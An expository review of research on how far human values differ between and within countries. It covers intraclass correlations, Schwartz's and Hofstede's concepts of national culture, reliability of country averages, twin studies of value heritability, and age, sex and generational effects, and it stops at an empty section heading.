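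Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, tested whether countries differ more in the behaviour that people associate with values than in the importance they attach to them. Their first study, of 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, found several meaningful differences between countries in the examples of behaviour that students gave. Hanel reports in his thesis that people in Britain, unlike those in Brazil, tended to link creativity with art and not with science, though this may depend on how the researchers presented the two. But the examples varied more within countries than between them. Making a question more concrete is therefore not enough to produce large differences between countries, and religion and sexuality may be special cases.

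The results also depend on who is sampled. Students around the world tend to be better off, more secular and more independent than other people in their country, so students from two countries may resemble each other more than the two populations do. This would lower the between-country variance. Palikot and colleagues infer that a difference found among students will probably hold in the wider population, while a similarity may not.

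The ICC can still be higher among students, because students within each country also resemble each other. In earlier studies based largely on students, differences between countries accounted for up to about 40 per cent of the variance in religiosity, compared with the 26 per cent that Palikot and colleagues found for religion in representative samples. The studies also differed in their questions and countries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling students, but it is evidence against the assumption that student samples always make countries look more alike.

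Researchers can also raise the ICC by combining several questions into one score. Suppose five questions each have a between-country variance of 0.30 and a within-country variance of 0.70. If a country that is high on one question is equally high on the others, averaging the five leaves the between-country variance at 0.30. If each person's deviations from the country's average are unrelated across the five questions, the within-country variance falls to 0.14 (0.70 / 5), and the ICC rises from 0.30 to 0.68. In practice, these deviations are related to some degree, so the rise would be smaller.

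Combining questions may help to explain a claim that seems to contradict the findings above. In 2010 Inglehart and Welzel wrote that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". They were describing their map of world cultures, which places each country by its average on two broad dimensions, each built from several questions, including ones about God and homosexuality. An ellipse showing the typical spread of people within a country covered only a tiny part of the map. Magun and colleagues object that this does not hold for Schwartz's values in Europe. Earlier work by two of them had found that the country averages there were much closer together than twice the standard deviation within a country. Combining questions can explain only part of the disagreement. Even with an ICC of 0.68, the populations of two countries would overlap by about 49 per cent on average.

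Minkov and Hofstede (2012) defended the idea of national cultures in another way. They grouped regions by their values and found that regions of the same country often fell into the same cluster. Magun and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with wide differences between individuals, because Minkov and Hofstede compared regional averages. Averaging several hundred people in each region nearly cancels out personal differences, so even a small national difference becomes visible, though comparing one person from each region would often miss it.

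The choice of countries affects both the size of the ICCs and the order of the topics. When Palikot and colleagues replaced countries with towns, regions or cultural zones, the pattern of results hardly changed (correlations above 0.92). But the correlation between the 59-country data and the larger set, which contains many more Western countries, was only 0.60. A topic that divides countries sharply in one set may therefore divide them much less in the other. Similarly, Fischer and Schwartz's data from 19 European countries cannot show how far Europeans differ from people elsewhere.

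## Whether culture requires shared values

Fischer and Schwartz found that few values both divide countries and unite the people within them. Whether this counts against national cultures depends on what a culture is. The case against them has four steps:

1. A nation's culture is a set of values that its members share and that may set them apart from people elsewhere.
2. If a nation has such a culture, its members largely agree about those values, and its averages differ clearly from those of other nations.
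3. Surveys find little of either. Most of the values that people agree on are the same everywhere, and where countries do differ, so do the people within them.
4. Countries therefore do not have cultures of values in this sense.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The survey findings are fairly secure for Schwartz's ten values, except perhaps for conformity. It is less clear how much agreement counts as sharing. Speakers of a language agree almost perfectly on what its everyday words mean, but no country's people agree that closely about power or tradition. A looser standard, such as a majority with similar priorities, would count more values as shared. But most of the dispute is about the definition in the first step.

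### Who defines culture as shared

The best-known definition of culture is Hofstede's. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* quotes it from a 2010 book as "the collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes the members of one group from those of another. This places culture inside people and implies that they share it. But Hofstede's method does not require everyone in a nation to share the same values, because he compares national averages. A nation can average higher than its neighbours on individualism even if many of its people are not individualists.

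In 2006, Schwartz described culture as a complex of meanings, norms and values "prevalent among people in a society", which implies that many people share those values. By 2014 he was calling culture a "latent, hypothetical construct" that researchers infer from its manifestations. Witte and colleagues quote both definitions in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020). They object that he kept measuring culture by averaging individuals' value scores, a method that fits the older definition better.

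### Culture outside individual minds

Schwartz (2014) set out the newer view in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings*, where he had to account for findings that included his own with Fischer. He defines latent culture as a society's normative value system, which lies outside individual minds and reaches people through institutions such as schools, courts and workplaces. If a country's schools rank pupils by their marks and its employers pay by results, people there are under steady pressure to be ambitious, even those who come to hate competition. A civil servant and a fisherman face different parts of that pressure and bring different temperaments to it. Schwartz therefore expects people in the same country to disagree widely, and does not take this as evidence that they lack a common culture.

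He also uses different dimensions to describe societies than to describe individuals. In his theory, every society has to settle how independent people are of their groups, how to get them to act responsibly towards one another, and how to treat the natural and social world. The answers range from autonomy to embeddedness, from egalitarianism to hierarchy, and from harmony to mastery. In an egalitarian society, for example, people are supposed to cooperate because they see each other as moral equals, while in a hierarchical one their duties depend on their rank.

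Redefining culture does not by itself refute the argument. If a culture could exist regardless of what individuals said, no survey of individuals could be evidence for or against it. Schwartz avoids this problem by claiming that latent culture influences everyone in a country to some extent, so it shows up in the country's average even though it is barely visible in any one person.

### Each person as a weak test item

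Schwartz compares countries to pupils taking an aptitude test, and the people in each country to the puzzles on the test. Whether a pupil solves a particular puzzle reveals little about her reasoning, because luck and familiarity with the topic also matter. Across pupils, success on one puzzle may correlate with success on another at only 0.10. A test with many such puzzles can still rank the pupils dependably, because the luck largely cancels out.

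The ICC, as the correlation between two people from the same country, corresponds to the correlation between two puzzles. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a test becomes as they lengthen it, then gives the reliability of a country average:

reliability = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Here k is the number of people surveyed in each country and R is the ICC. The formula is another way of writing

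between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance / k)

With an ICC of 0.10 and 20 people, for example, this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 / 20), or 0.69.

| People per country | Reliability if the ICC is 0.10 | Reliability if the ICC is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A reliability of 0.99 means that if researchers surveyed another 1,000 people in each country, the new averages would correlate with the old ones at 0.99. Schwartz is therefore right that a country's average can be reliable even when its people disagree widely.

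But a reliable average proves little. The right-hand column shows that with 1,000 people per group, the averages are reliable even if the groups account for only 1 per cent of the variance. If trade accounted for that share of the variance in how people valued security, a large survey would rank the trades consistently, but few people would conclude that each trade had its own normative value system.

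A reliable average may also reflect a composition effect. If one country scores higher than another on tradition only because its population is older, every large survey will find the same gap. Similarly, a reasoning test with long questions may give consistent scores because it measures how fast pupils read. Psychologists call this a question of validity, and adding more questions of the same kind does not settle it.

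### Spain and the United States

Schwartz's scores for egalitarianism provide an example of a dependable difference between countries. Country averages have a mean of 4.69 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The United States scores 4.68 and Spain scores 5.23, a gap of 0.55, or about two standard deviations. If country averages follow a bell curve, only about 2 per cent of countries would score higher than Spain.

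If the ICC for egalitarianism is 0.10, the standard deviation within countries is 0.81, three times the standard deviation between countries. The gap between the Spanish and American averages is then 0.68 of a within-country standard deviation. The two populations would overlap by 73 per cent, and about a quarter of Americans would be more egalitarian than the average Spaniard. A random Spaniard would score higher than a random American 68 per cent of the time.

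The gap is large compared with the differences among countries but modest compared with those among individuals, because individuals vary much more than country averages do. With 200 people in each country, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation from one pair of samples to the next) would be about 0.08, or a seventh of its size, so the gap is unlikely to be a sampling accident.

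A larger sample would not remove a translation error, however. If the Spanish wording raised every Spaniard's egalitarianism score by 0.3, more than half of the gap would come from the translation. The standard error of Spain's average would fall from 0.18 with 20 people to 0.03 with 1,000, but the bias would still be 0.3. The bias would count as a true difference in the Spearman-Brown formula, because another sample of Spaniards would read the same translation.

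### Averages that describe nobody

Psychologists building a scale check that its items correlate and drop those that do not. Witte and colleagues point out that culture researchers average people's scores without a similar check. They think this is especially risky for Schwartz's values, because people on opposite sides of his circle have opposite priorities.

Witte and colleagues describe an ideal type of person for each of the ten values. Someone who puts stimulation first should rank its neighbours on the circle next and the values on the far side last. Tied values share the average of their ranks, and tradition and conformity count as equally far round the circle. The table applies this rule to stimulation and to security, and averages the ranks for an invented country split evenly between the two types.

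| Value | Stimulation type | Security type | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 2.5 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Stimulation | 1 | 9.5 | 5.25 |
| Hedonism | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Achievement | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Power | 6.5 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Security | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Conformity | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Tradition | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Benevolence | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Universalism | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6 |

Power has the best average rank, although nobody in the country puts it first. The ten averages are so close together that the country seems to have hardly any priorities, even though its people have strong, opposing ones. A larger sample would only estimate the same misleading averages more precisely.

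Witte and colleagues propose comparing distributions instead. They correlate each person's ranking of values with the ten ideal types and assign the person to a type if the correlation is at least 0.50, leaving everyone else unclassified. They then rank the types in each country from most to least common and compare the countries' rankings. Using two rounds of the European Social Survey, they arrive at two dimensions of culture, alteration against preservation and amenability against dominance, in place of Schwartz's three.

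In the invented country, this method would show two types tied for first. It also loses some information, since a type can rank first whether it includes 60 per cent of the population or 20. It still infers culture from individuals' values, so it cannot show whether a value system exists outside those individuals.

Averages also don't show how attitudes are related to each other. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020) used the sixth wave of the World Values Survey to draw a network of attitudes for each country. Two attitudes are linked if people's answers about them are correlated after controlling for the other attitudes. Many pairs of countries had similar average attitudes but different networks, while others had similar networks but different averages. The networks of Pakistan and Thailand have about the same density of links, but the links often differ in sign, so two attitudes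 that are positively correlated in one country may be negatively correlated in the other.

### Nations as centres of gravity

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend national averages more boldly than Schwartz does. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences among individuals cannot show that a nation has no culture. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws people who grow up in a nation towards its central tendency. In their account, religions, regions and classes also attract their members, but these smaller groups remain subject to the nation's pull.

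Their evidence comes from the World Values Survey. When they plotted individuals by their values, the people of each nation clustered in concentric circles around the national average. This pattern fits the idea of gravity but is weak evidence for it, because any population with many people near its average and fewer further out will produce such circles, whether or not anything draws people towards the centre.

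Akaliyski and colleagues also averaged people's values by town and by region, and found that nations accounted for most of the differences among these averages. They call this the "miracle of aggregation". A calculation with invented figures shows how it works. Suppose that 10 per cent of the variance in a value lies between countries, 2 per cent between towns in the same country and 88 per cent between people in the same town. If researchers survey 100 people in each town, the variance of the town averages is

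0.10 + 0.02 + 0.88 / 100 = 0.129

Countries account for 0.10 of this, or 78 per cent. The same answers gave an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.10 for individuals, who differ as much as before.

If towns in the same country had differed as much as countries do, nations would have accounted for only about 48 per cent. The finding of Akaliyski and colleagues is therefore evidence that towns in the same country resemble one another, but not that the people living in them do.

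Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, had used a similar method on 299 regions of 28 countries in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. A computer program grouped the regions whose average answers to 26 questions from the World Values Survey were most similar. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew many of the borders, 58 of the 64 regions still clustered with other regions of their own country. *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013) extended this to Europe and added randomly formed groups of people from the same nation. These groups are a useful benchmark because large random samples from one nation should have nearly the same averages.

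*National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019) reports that Minkov and Hofstede arrived at their 26 questions by trial and error. If they kept the questions that gave tidy clusters, it is less surprising that the clusters are tidy.

### Whether nations are the right unit

Van Pinxteren's main objection is that regional averages may not show differences between ethnic groups. If a country has two ethnic groups and both are spread evenly over its regions, every regional average will equal the national one, however much the groups differ. He therefore compared ethnic and language groups, using the 2014–15 Afrobarometer survey. In the 26 sub-Saharan countries with more than one such group in the data, 126 of 187 groups (67 per cent) clustered with others from their own country, compared with the 91 per cent Minkov and Hofstede found for regions.

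The results varied widely by country. All nine groups in Botswana formed a single cluster, but Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine clusters, and Zambia's four groups were each in a different one. Van Pinxteren concludes that national culture is a usable concept in some African countries and not in others.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the surveys asked different questions. Afrobarometer mostly covers politics, and van Pinxteren's 32 questions include how well the president is doing and whether the country is heading in the right direction. People in one country have the same president whatever their culture, which makes them look more alike than their values alone would. On the other hand, some groups had as few as 50 respondents, so chance could have separated groups that belong together.

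*Does Country Equate with Culture?* found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries, and suggests that it may be better to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies than of national cultures. Akaliyski and colleagues disagree, because in their data ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groups explained almost nothing beyond what nations did.

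The share of variation in values attributed to nation can depend on whether researchers enter nation or religion into the calculation first. Suppose everyone in one country is Catholic, everyone in another is Protestant, and their values differ only because of religion. If researchers enter nation first, it will account for the whole difference, and religion will add nothing even though it was the cause. Real countries are more mixed, but wherever religion and nationality overlap, whichever is entered first accounts for the variance they share.

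Regions can also qualify as cultural units, even within a nation that is itself one. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* proposes that a unit is meaningful if its averages reproduce a known dimension of culture, along with some of that dimension's causes and consequences. Sixty Russian regions met this criterion in data from 18,768 people. Their averages produced a dimension of individualism and collectivism that resembled the one found among nations and was similarly related to wealth.

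How united a nation is may have consequences of its own. The preprint *Geographically Segregated Culture is associated with Lower Mobility* used answers from more than 260,000 people in 95 countries to measure cultural distances between the regions, ethnic groups, religions, education levels and classes within each country. National averages would not reveal these distances. The preprint links geographical divisions to lower social mobility, weaker democracy and a risk of civil conflict. These are associations, so conflict may have produced some of the divisions.

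### Comparing societies and comparing minds

*Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the dispute to researchers in two fields holding each other to the wrong standards. Cross-cultural psychologists study how culture shapes individual minds, and they look for traits that supposedly exist whether or not anyone measures them. Comparative culturologists, the paper's term for those who follow Hofstede, study how societies differ. They create their dimensions by combining variables that correlate across societies, and these variables need not have a single underlying cause. Minkov and colleagues call such a combination an "ecological manifold".

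An index of economic development works in a similar way. It might combine income, schooling and life expectancy because countries that are high on one tend to be high on the others. The index would still be useful for comparing countries even if the best-educated people within each country did not live the longest. Minkov and colleagues therefore argue that psychologists and culturologists cannot validate their scales in the same way. Psychologists usually want the questions in a scale to correlate among individuals, whereas culturologists need them to correlate among nations.

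A culturologist can accept that people in a nation do not share its values and still compare national averages. But a manifold describes how nations differ without explaining why people in them think as they do. Schwartz makes the stronger claim that a latent culture puts pressure on individuals. Akaliyski and colleagues also make a stronger claim when they describe culture as a gravitational field that draws people in, although four of them also co-wrote the paper on manifolds. Reliable averages are enough to justify using national scores as summaries, but the claim that national culture changes individuals needs evidence that people would have had different values if they had grown up elsewhere.

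The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is also true of its members. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) argues that writers on national culture often commit an extreme form of it, in which national culture determines what people do and leaves no room for other influences or for choice. The evidence from averages does not support that view. In the example above, a manager who expected a job applicant to be more egalitarian than an American applicant, knowing only that she was Spanish, would be wrong about a third of the time.

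### Asking people what their society values

If culture lies outside individual minds, researchers can also ask people what their society expects of them. In *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015) asked 1,456 university students in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Turkey and the United Kingdom to rate values from Schwartz's survey on two seven-point scales. The first scale ran from unimportant to important "to me". The second ran from values the student was free to choose to values society expected the student to strive for. Vauclair and colleagues call a rating on the second scale a prescriptive value.

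They then subtracted each student's rating of conservation (security, conformity and tradition) from their rating of openness to change. Half the students rated one list of values and the other half rated a different list, so each result could be checked in a second group.

Countries whose students personally favoured openness were mostly those where students thought society expected it. The correlation between the two country averages was 0.85 with one list and 0.67 with the other. Among individuals, the correlations were 0.13 and −0.01, so what students valued was almost unrelated to what they thought society expected of them. This is roughly what Schwartz's theory predicts, because individual perceptions are noisy and averages reveal the common pressure. But with only eight countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and only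 the 0.85 does.

Vauclair and colleagues also asked how wrong the students thought suicide, euthanasia, prostitution, divorce and abortion were. Students who personally favoured openness were more lenient. A student's own view of what society expected made no reliable difference once personal values were taken into account. But students were more lenient in countries where students, on average, saw openness as the stronger expectation, even after allowing for their personal values, religiosity and politics. Vauclair and colleagues conclude that prescriptive values are a property of groups.

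Countries' average expectations and average personal values were too closely related to enter the same analysis, so the data cannot separate their effects. A country's divorce laws or dominant religion could also have influenced both its expectations and its students' moral views.

Prescriptive values, meaning what people think their society expects, do not support the idea that a culture is shared either. The share of variance that lies between countries is the square of the correlation between students' ratings and their country's average. For personal values, this share was about 14 per cent with one list and 23 per cent with the other. For society's expectations, it was only 9 and 6 per cent. Relative to the differences between countries, students varied even more in what they thought their society expected than in what they wanted for themselves. Careless answers are unlikely to explain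 this, since the ratings of expectations were at least as consistent from item to item as the personal ones.

The students did see a difference between themselves and their societies. On average, they rated openness above conservation for themselves, by 0.4 points with one list and 0.6 with the other. When they rated what society expected, conservation was ahead by 0.75 and 0.98 points. If they were right, many of them lived under expectations they did not share. This is possible under Schwartz's definition of culture but not under the definition by sharing. The response scale may exaggerate the contrast, because it set expectation against free choice, and it is hard to describe a value such as freedom as something society demands. Students are also younger than most of the people whose expectations they were describing. Asking their parents' generation both questions would show whether older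 people hold the values the students attributed to society or also feel pressed to be more conservative than they are.

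## Why people in the same country hold different values

The differences within a country that researchers often call "individual" can come from four sources. A woman who values tradition far more than the average person in her country may have inherited a disposition to prefer the familiar. Her social position may also incline her towards custom, for example if she is old or left school early. Personal experience may have had the same effect, for example if her parish looked after her when her husband died. The rest of the difference is unexplained, and includes both influences nobody measured and random error in her answers.

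The within-country share of the variance is what remains after researchers subtract the country averages. It combines all the differences between people in the same country, so a share of 90 per cent does not show how much comes from genes, age or careless answers. To separate these sources, researchers need to compare relatives to study disposition, ask about age and schooling to study social position, and interview the same people repeatedly to study experience.

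### How twin studies work

Parents and children tend to have similar values. Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, cite an average correlation of 0.44 between parents and sons across Schwartz's ten values. But parents give their children both genes and an upbringing, so the correlation alone cannot separate their effects.

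Twins help because there are two kinds. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike in a value than fraternal twins, the likely reason is their greater genetic similarity. The method divides the variance among people into three components:

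- A, the genetic component, whose share of the variance is called heritability
- C, the shared environment, which makes twins from the same family alike (their parents' income, for example)
- E, the non-shared environment, which makes them differ (separate friends or illnesses, for example), together with random error

If A, C and E are shares that add up to 1, then

identical-twin correlation = A + C

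fraternal-twin correlation = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so A is twice the difference between the correlations. C is the identical-twin correlation minus A, and E is 1 minus the identical-twin correlation.

Schermer and colleagues found that tradition scores correlated at 0.52 between identical twins and 0.34 between fraternal twins. These correlations give A = 2 × (0.52 − 0.34) = 0.36, C = 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.16 and E = 1 − 0.52 = 0.48.

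### Heritability of Schwartz's values

Schermer and colleagues gave the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33, including 133 identical and 138 fraternal pairs. They corrected the scores for age and sex, then used a statistical model that chooses the best-fitting shares and does not allow negative ones:

| Value | Identical-twin correlation | Fraternal-twin correlation | Heritability (95% interval) | Shared environment | Non-shared environment and error |
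|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.29 | 0.22 | 15% (0–42) | 14% | 71% |
| Stimulation | 0.20 | 0.07 | 19% (0–33) | 0% | 81% |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | 0.14 | 18% (0–36) | 5% | 77% |
| Achievement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0% (0–25) | 14% | 86% |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.19 | 11% (0–39) | 14% | 75% |
| Security | 0.32 | 0.13 | 31% (0–44) | 0% | 69% |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.00 | 38% (20–50) | 0% | 62% |
| Tradition | 0.52 | 0.34 | 38% (1–62) | 15% | 48% |
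| Benevolence | 0.33 | 0.01 | 28% (4–42) | 0% | 72% |
| Universalism | 0.35 | 0.19 | 33% (0–47) | 2% | 65% |

Schermer and colleagues report a genetic component for every value except achievement, but the intervals around their estimates exclude zero only for conformity, tradition and benevolence. The sample is too small to tell whether stimulation is really more heritable than power.

For conformity, the simple formula would give a heritability of 88 per cent and a shared environment of −44 per cent, which is impossible. If genetic effects add up, fraternal twins should be at least half as alike as identical ones, but the correlation for fraternal twins was zero. Chance could explain this, since the interval for that correlation runs from −0.17 to 0.16. Dominance, in which the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy, could also explain it, but the sample was too small to test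 for this.

The last column combines experience with error. Internal consistency, or how well a person's answers to the portraits for the same value agree, is one guide to the error. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.83 for achievement. Taken as reliabilities, these figures imply that error makes up 49 per cent of the variance in tradition, which is enough to account for its entire last column. For achievement, error makes up 17 per cent, which leaves 69 per cent for experiences that one twin had and the other did not. This calculation probably overstates the error in tradition, because the portraits for tradition cover both custom and humility.

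Other studies also find a genetic component, but its size varies. *A Behavior Genetic Study of the Connection Between Social Values and Personality* (2011) used an older questionnaire, the Rokeach Value Survey, and found heritability ranging from 36 per cent for enjoyment to 63 per cent for prosocial values. The review *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most values.

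*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) compared 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 with 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Shared genes accounted for most of the resemblance between parents and children, and the study found no evidence that parents made their children's values like their own in any other way. Parents may still affect their children's values without creating a resemblance, for instance if one child follows a strict father and the other rebels.

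### What heritability does and doesn't show

The twin method assumes that the environmental influences on values are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike, the method may count the effect as genetic. It also assumes that parents do not choose partners with similar values. If devout people marry each other, fraternal twins will share more than half of the genes that influence devoutness, and the method will underestimate heritability. The method also assumes that twins are typical of other people.

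Studies of twins who grew up apart avoid the problem of a shared home. Schermer and colleagues cite one on work values, which found heritability ranging from 18 per cent for altruism to 56 per cent for achievement. Research on personality gives more reason for caution about twin estimates. Twin studies usually put the heritability of the main traits at 40 to 50 per cent. But according to PsyPost's *Life satisfaction and personality share strong genetic roots, new findings reveal*, similarity between ordinary siblings, or between parents and children, is only around 15 per cent. If that figure is a correlation, it implies a heritability of at most about 30 per cent, since these relatives share half their genes.

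Heritability within a population also does not explain why two populations differ. Suppose a population splits at random into two countries, so that their genes are the same on average. Schools in one country then teach respect for custom, which raises everyone's tradition score by 0.5. Adding 0.5 to every score changes neither the variance within that country nor its twin correlations. Researchers would still find a heritability of 38 per cent in both countries, although the gap between their average scores came entirely from schooling.

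Likewise, low heritability within each country would not prove that the gap between them was environmental. Heritability also depends on how much people's circumstances vary. If a government gave all children the same schooling, differences due to schooling would shrink and heritability would rise, without any change in anyone's genes.

### Sex, education and religion

Differences in values between social groups are mostly small. Hanel and colleagues' figures imply a typical gap of 0.18 standard deviations, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance when the two groups are of equal size.

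Women and men differ more on some values than on others. Among the Australian twins, women scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than men on benevolence and 0.37 higher on universalism, while men scored 0.46 higher on power. The sexes hardly differed on tradition. The gap in benevolence was the widest of the ten values, and sex accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in benevolence scores. Knafo and Spinath's *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* found that boys and girls aged 7 to 11 already differed in how important they considered benevolence and achievement.

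Education is harder to isolate because it is correlated with occupation and income. *Valores humanos*, an analysis of 13 EU countries from 2002 to 2018, used the European Social Survey's data on education and occupation to study social class. More values differed by class than by age, and for the values people ranked highest, class mattered more than age or country.

The tradition scale covers religious customs, so devout people score higher on it partly by definition. A correlation between religiosity and tradition is therefore weaker evidence about causes than one between religiosity and, say, hedonism.

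### Whether age and sex matter equally everywhere

Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020) surveyed 21,362 people in 20 countries through online panels, using Gouveia's list of six kinds of value. Interactive values resemble benevolence, normative values resemble tradition and conformity, and existence values resemble security. Promotion values resemble power and achievement, excitement values resemble hedonism and stimulation, and suprapersonal values include knowledge and maturity.

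Women rated interactive and existence values about 0.2 points higher than men did on a seven-point scale. Men rated excitement values 0.16 points higher and promotion values 0.11 points higher. These gaps are roughly 0.1 to 0.2 within-country standard deviations. Older people rated interactive, normative and existence values higher, and promotion and excitement values lower.

Some of these gaps do not reflect differences in priority. When Vilar and colleagues removed the overlap between the six scores, the age differences in existence values largely disappeared, and the sex difference in normative values reversed, with men scoring higher.

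They then tested whether a country's income, individualism or gender equality altered the effects of age and sex. They reported four of the 36 combinations as significant, but chance alone would produce about two. They concluded that age and sex differences are broadly similar across countries. Miles and Yeh (2022), by contrast, found that the effects of demographic traits on values vary by country.

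The two findings are compatible. Effects can vary between countries without following national income, individualism or gender equality, and 20 countries are too few to detect weak links with these factors. Effects did vary in the 20-country data, where the sex gap in interactive values averaged 0.19 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 across countries. If the gaps follow a bell curve, they would range from almost zero to 0.4 points in most countries. Excitement values fell with age on average, but by the same reasoning they would rise with age in about one country in five. A researcher who applies the average effect of age or sex to a particular country may therefore get its size wrong, and sometimes its direction, though the error would usually be small compared with the differences among individuals.

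### Ageing and generation

Older people may value tradition more because they have aged or because they grew up in a more traditional time. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, however many people it includes, because everyone of the same age was born at about the same time. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) compared 80,814 people, but it compared different people at different ages, so it cannot separate the explanations either.

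Repeating the comparison in more countries does not settle the question either. *Values and adult age* (Robinson, 2012) examined 12 European countries in 2002 and again in 2008, and found much the same age differences everywhere, except for self-enhancement in Spain. Ageing would produce this pattern, but so would a change between generations that affected all of these countries.

Following the same people over time is more informative than comparing age groups in a single survey. Suppose that sixty-year-olds score 0.5 higher than thirty-year-olds on how much they value security, and that people's scores rise by 0.01 a year as they age. Thirty years of ageing then account for 0.3 of the gap, and generation may account for the other 0.2. This calculation assumes that events did not change everyone's values in the meantime. People live through events as they age, so if their security scores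 rise during a financial crisis, the cause could be ageing or the crisis.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. They found clear differences in values between generations. Individuals' values also changed, mainly among Millennials (born between 1980 and 1992), while those of the oldest generation did not. Some values, such as hedonism and conformity, were stable in adults, but security and self-direction became more important, and power and stimulation became less important.

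This partly supports Inglehart's view that values settle early, though his cut-off in adolescence looks too early. But the evidence is mixed. Another analysis of the same Dutch panel, with 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, found few differences between generations and found that values kept changing into late adulthood.

People can also keep their position relative to others while the average changes. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people three times between the ages of 20 and 28. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores for the same value averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so those who cared most about power at 20 were usually still near the top at 24. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important, and achievement became less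 important. Power became less important among the Dutch adults, so a trend in one group's twenties may not hold for other groups or later ages.

### Choosing a life and adapting to it

People partly choose their circumstances, and their values can guide the choice. If final-year business students value power more than psychology students do, their courses may have changed their values (socialisation), or people who already valued power may have chosen to study business (selection). Researchers can separate the two by measuring values at the start of the courses and again later. If the gap is 0.4 points at the start and 0.5 at the end, selection accounts for 0.4, and the extra 0.1 suggests socialisation.

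*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) applied this approach to police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three studies, people's values already suited their new lives early in the transition. Socialisation was clearest among the migrants, whose lives had changed in more ways. The early measurements may overstate selection a little, since someone who has decided to join the police may start to think like an officer before training begins.

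Selection also makes the effects of genes and environment hard to separate. Suppose that people with an inherited taste for novelty move to large cities, and city life then strengthens that taste. Identical twins will be more alike than fraternal twins in whether they move, so researchers using the twin method will count the effect of the city as genetic. Circumstances can therefore matter even when heritability is high.

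Personal experience may shape values even when people's circumstances look the same. *Happiness may Shape What We Value* (Ye, Bardi and Ng, 2025) repeatedly measured the moods, life satisfaction and values of students in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom as they started university. It suggests that people may become more open to new experiences when life is going well and hold on to the familiar when it is not. If so, two students on the same course could come to hold different values because one of them was lonely.

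### Social groups as cultures

Greenfield (2013), in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, argues that much of what researchers call individual variation is cultural. In her view, values adapt to living conditions. Poor, rural, isolated communities with little formal schooling favour collectivist values, while rich, urban, commercial societies favour individualist ones. Most countries include both kinds of setting, and so have several cultures. For example, a lawyer in Lagos may share more values with a lawyer in London than with a Nigerian farmer.

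In her reply to Schwartz's account of latent culture, Greenfield keeps the older idea that a culture consists of shared values, but no longer assumes that the group sharing them is a nation.

The evidence for Greenfield's argument is mixed. The European findings on social class fit it, but Hanel and colleagues found wider gaps between countries than between groups with different education or income. The twin results are a bigger problem for her argument. Fraternal twins grow up with the same parents, neighbourhood and family income, yet in the Australian study the correlation between their values never exceeded 0.34 and was close to zero for conformity and benevolence. If the conditions of childhood largely determined values, these twins would be much more alike. Greenfield's theory partly allows for this, because she also argues that individualist societies encourage people to be different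 from one another, but such differences are not values that a social group shares.

Greenfield also predicts that the within-country share of variance has grown. She argues that cities, schools and the internet have made countries more alike, while economic inequality and individualism have made people within them less alike. She doubts that Fischer and Schwartz would have obtained their result some decades earlier, and thinks it no coincidence that Hofstede treated countries as the unit of consensus in 1980. Comparing the two studies provides only weak evidence for her prediction, because they used different questions and surveyed different people, and Hofstede compared national averages. A proper test would require asking representative samples in the same countries the same questions over several decades, and checking whether the within-country share had risen.

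## Why average values differ from country to country

Country averages differ partly because of composition effects, which come from differences in the makeup of the population, such as a larger share of graduates in one country than in another. They can also differ because of contextual effects, which are differences between similar people that arise from where they live. For example, graduates in one country may value self-direction more than graduates of the same age in another.

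### Composition and context

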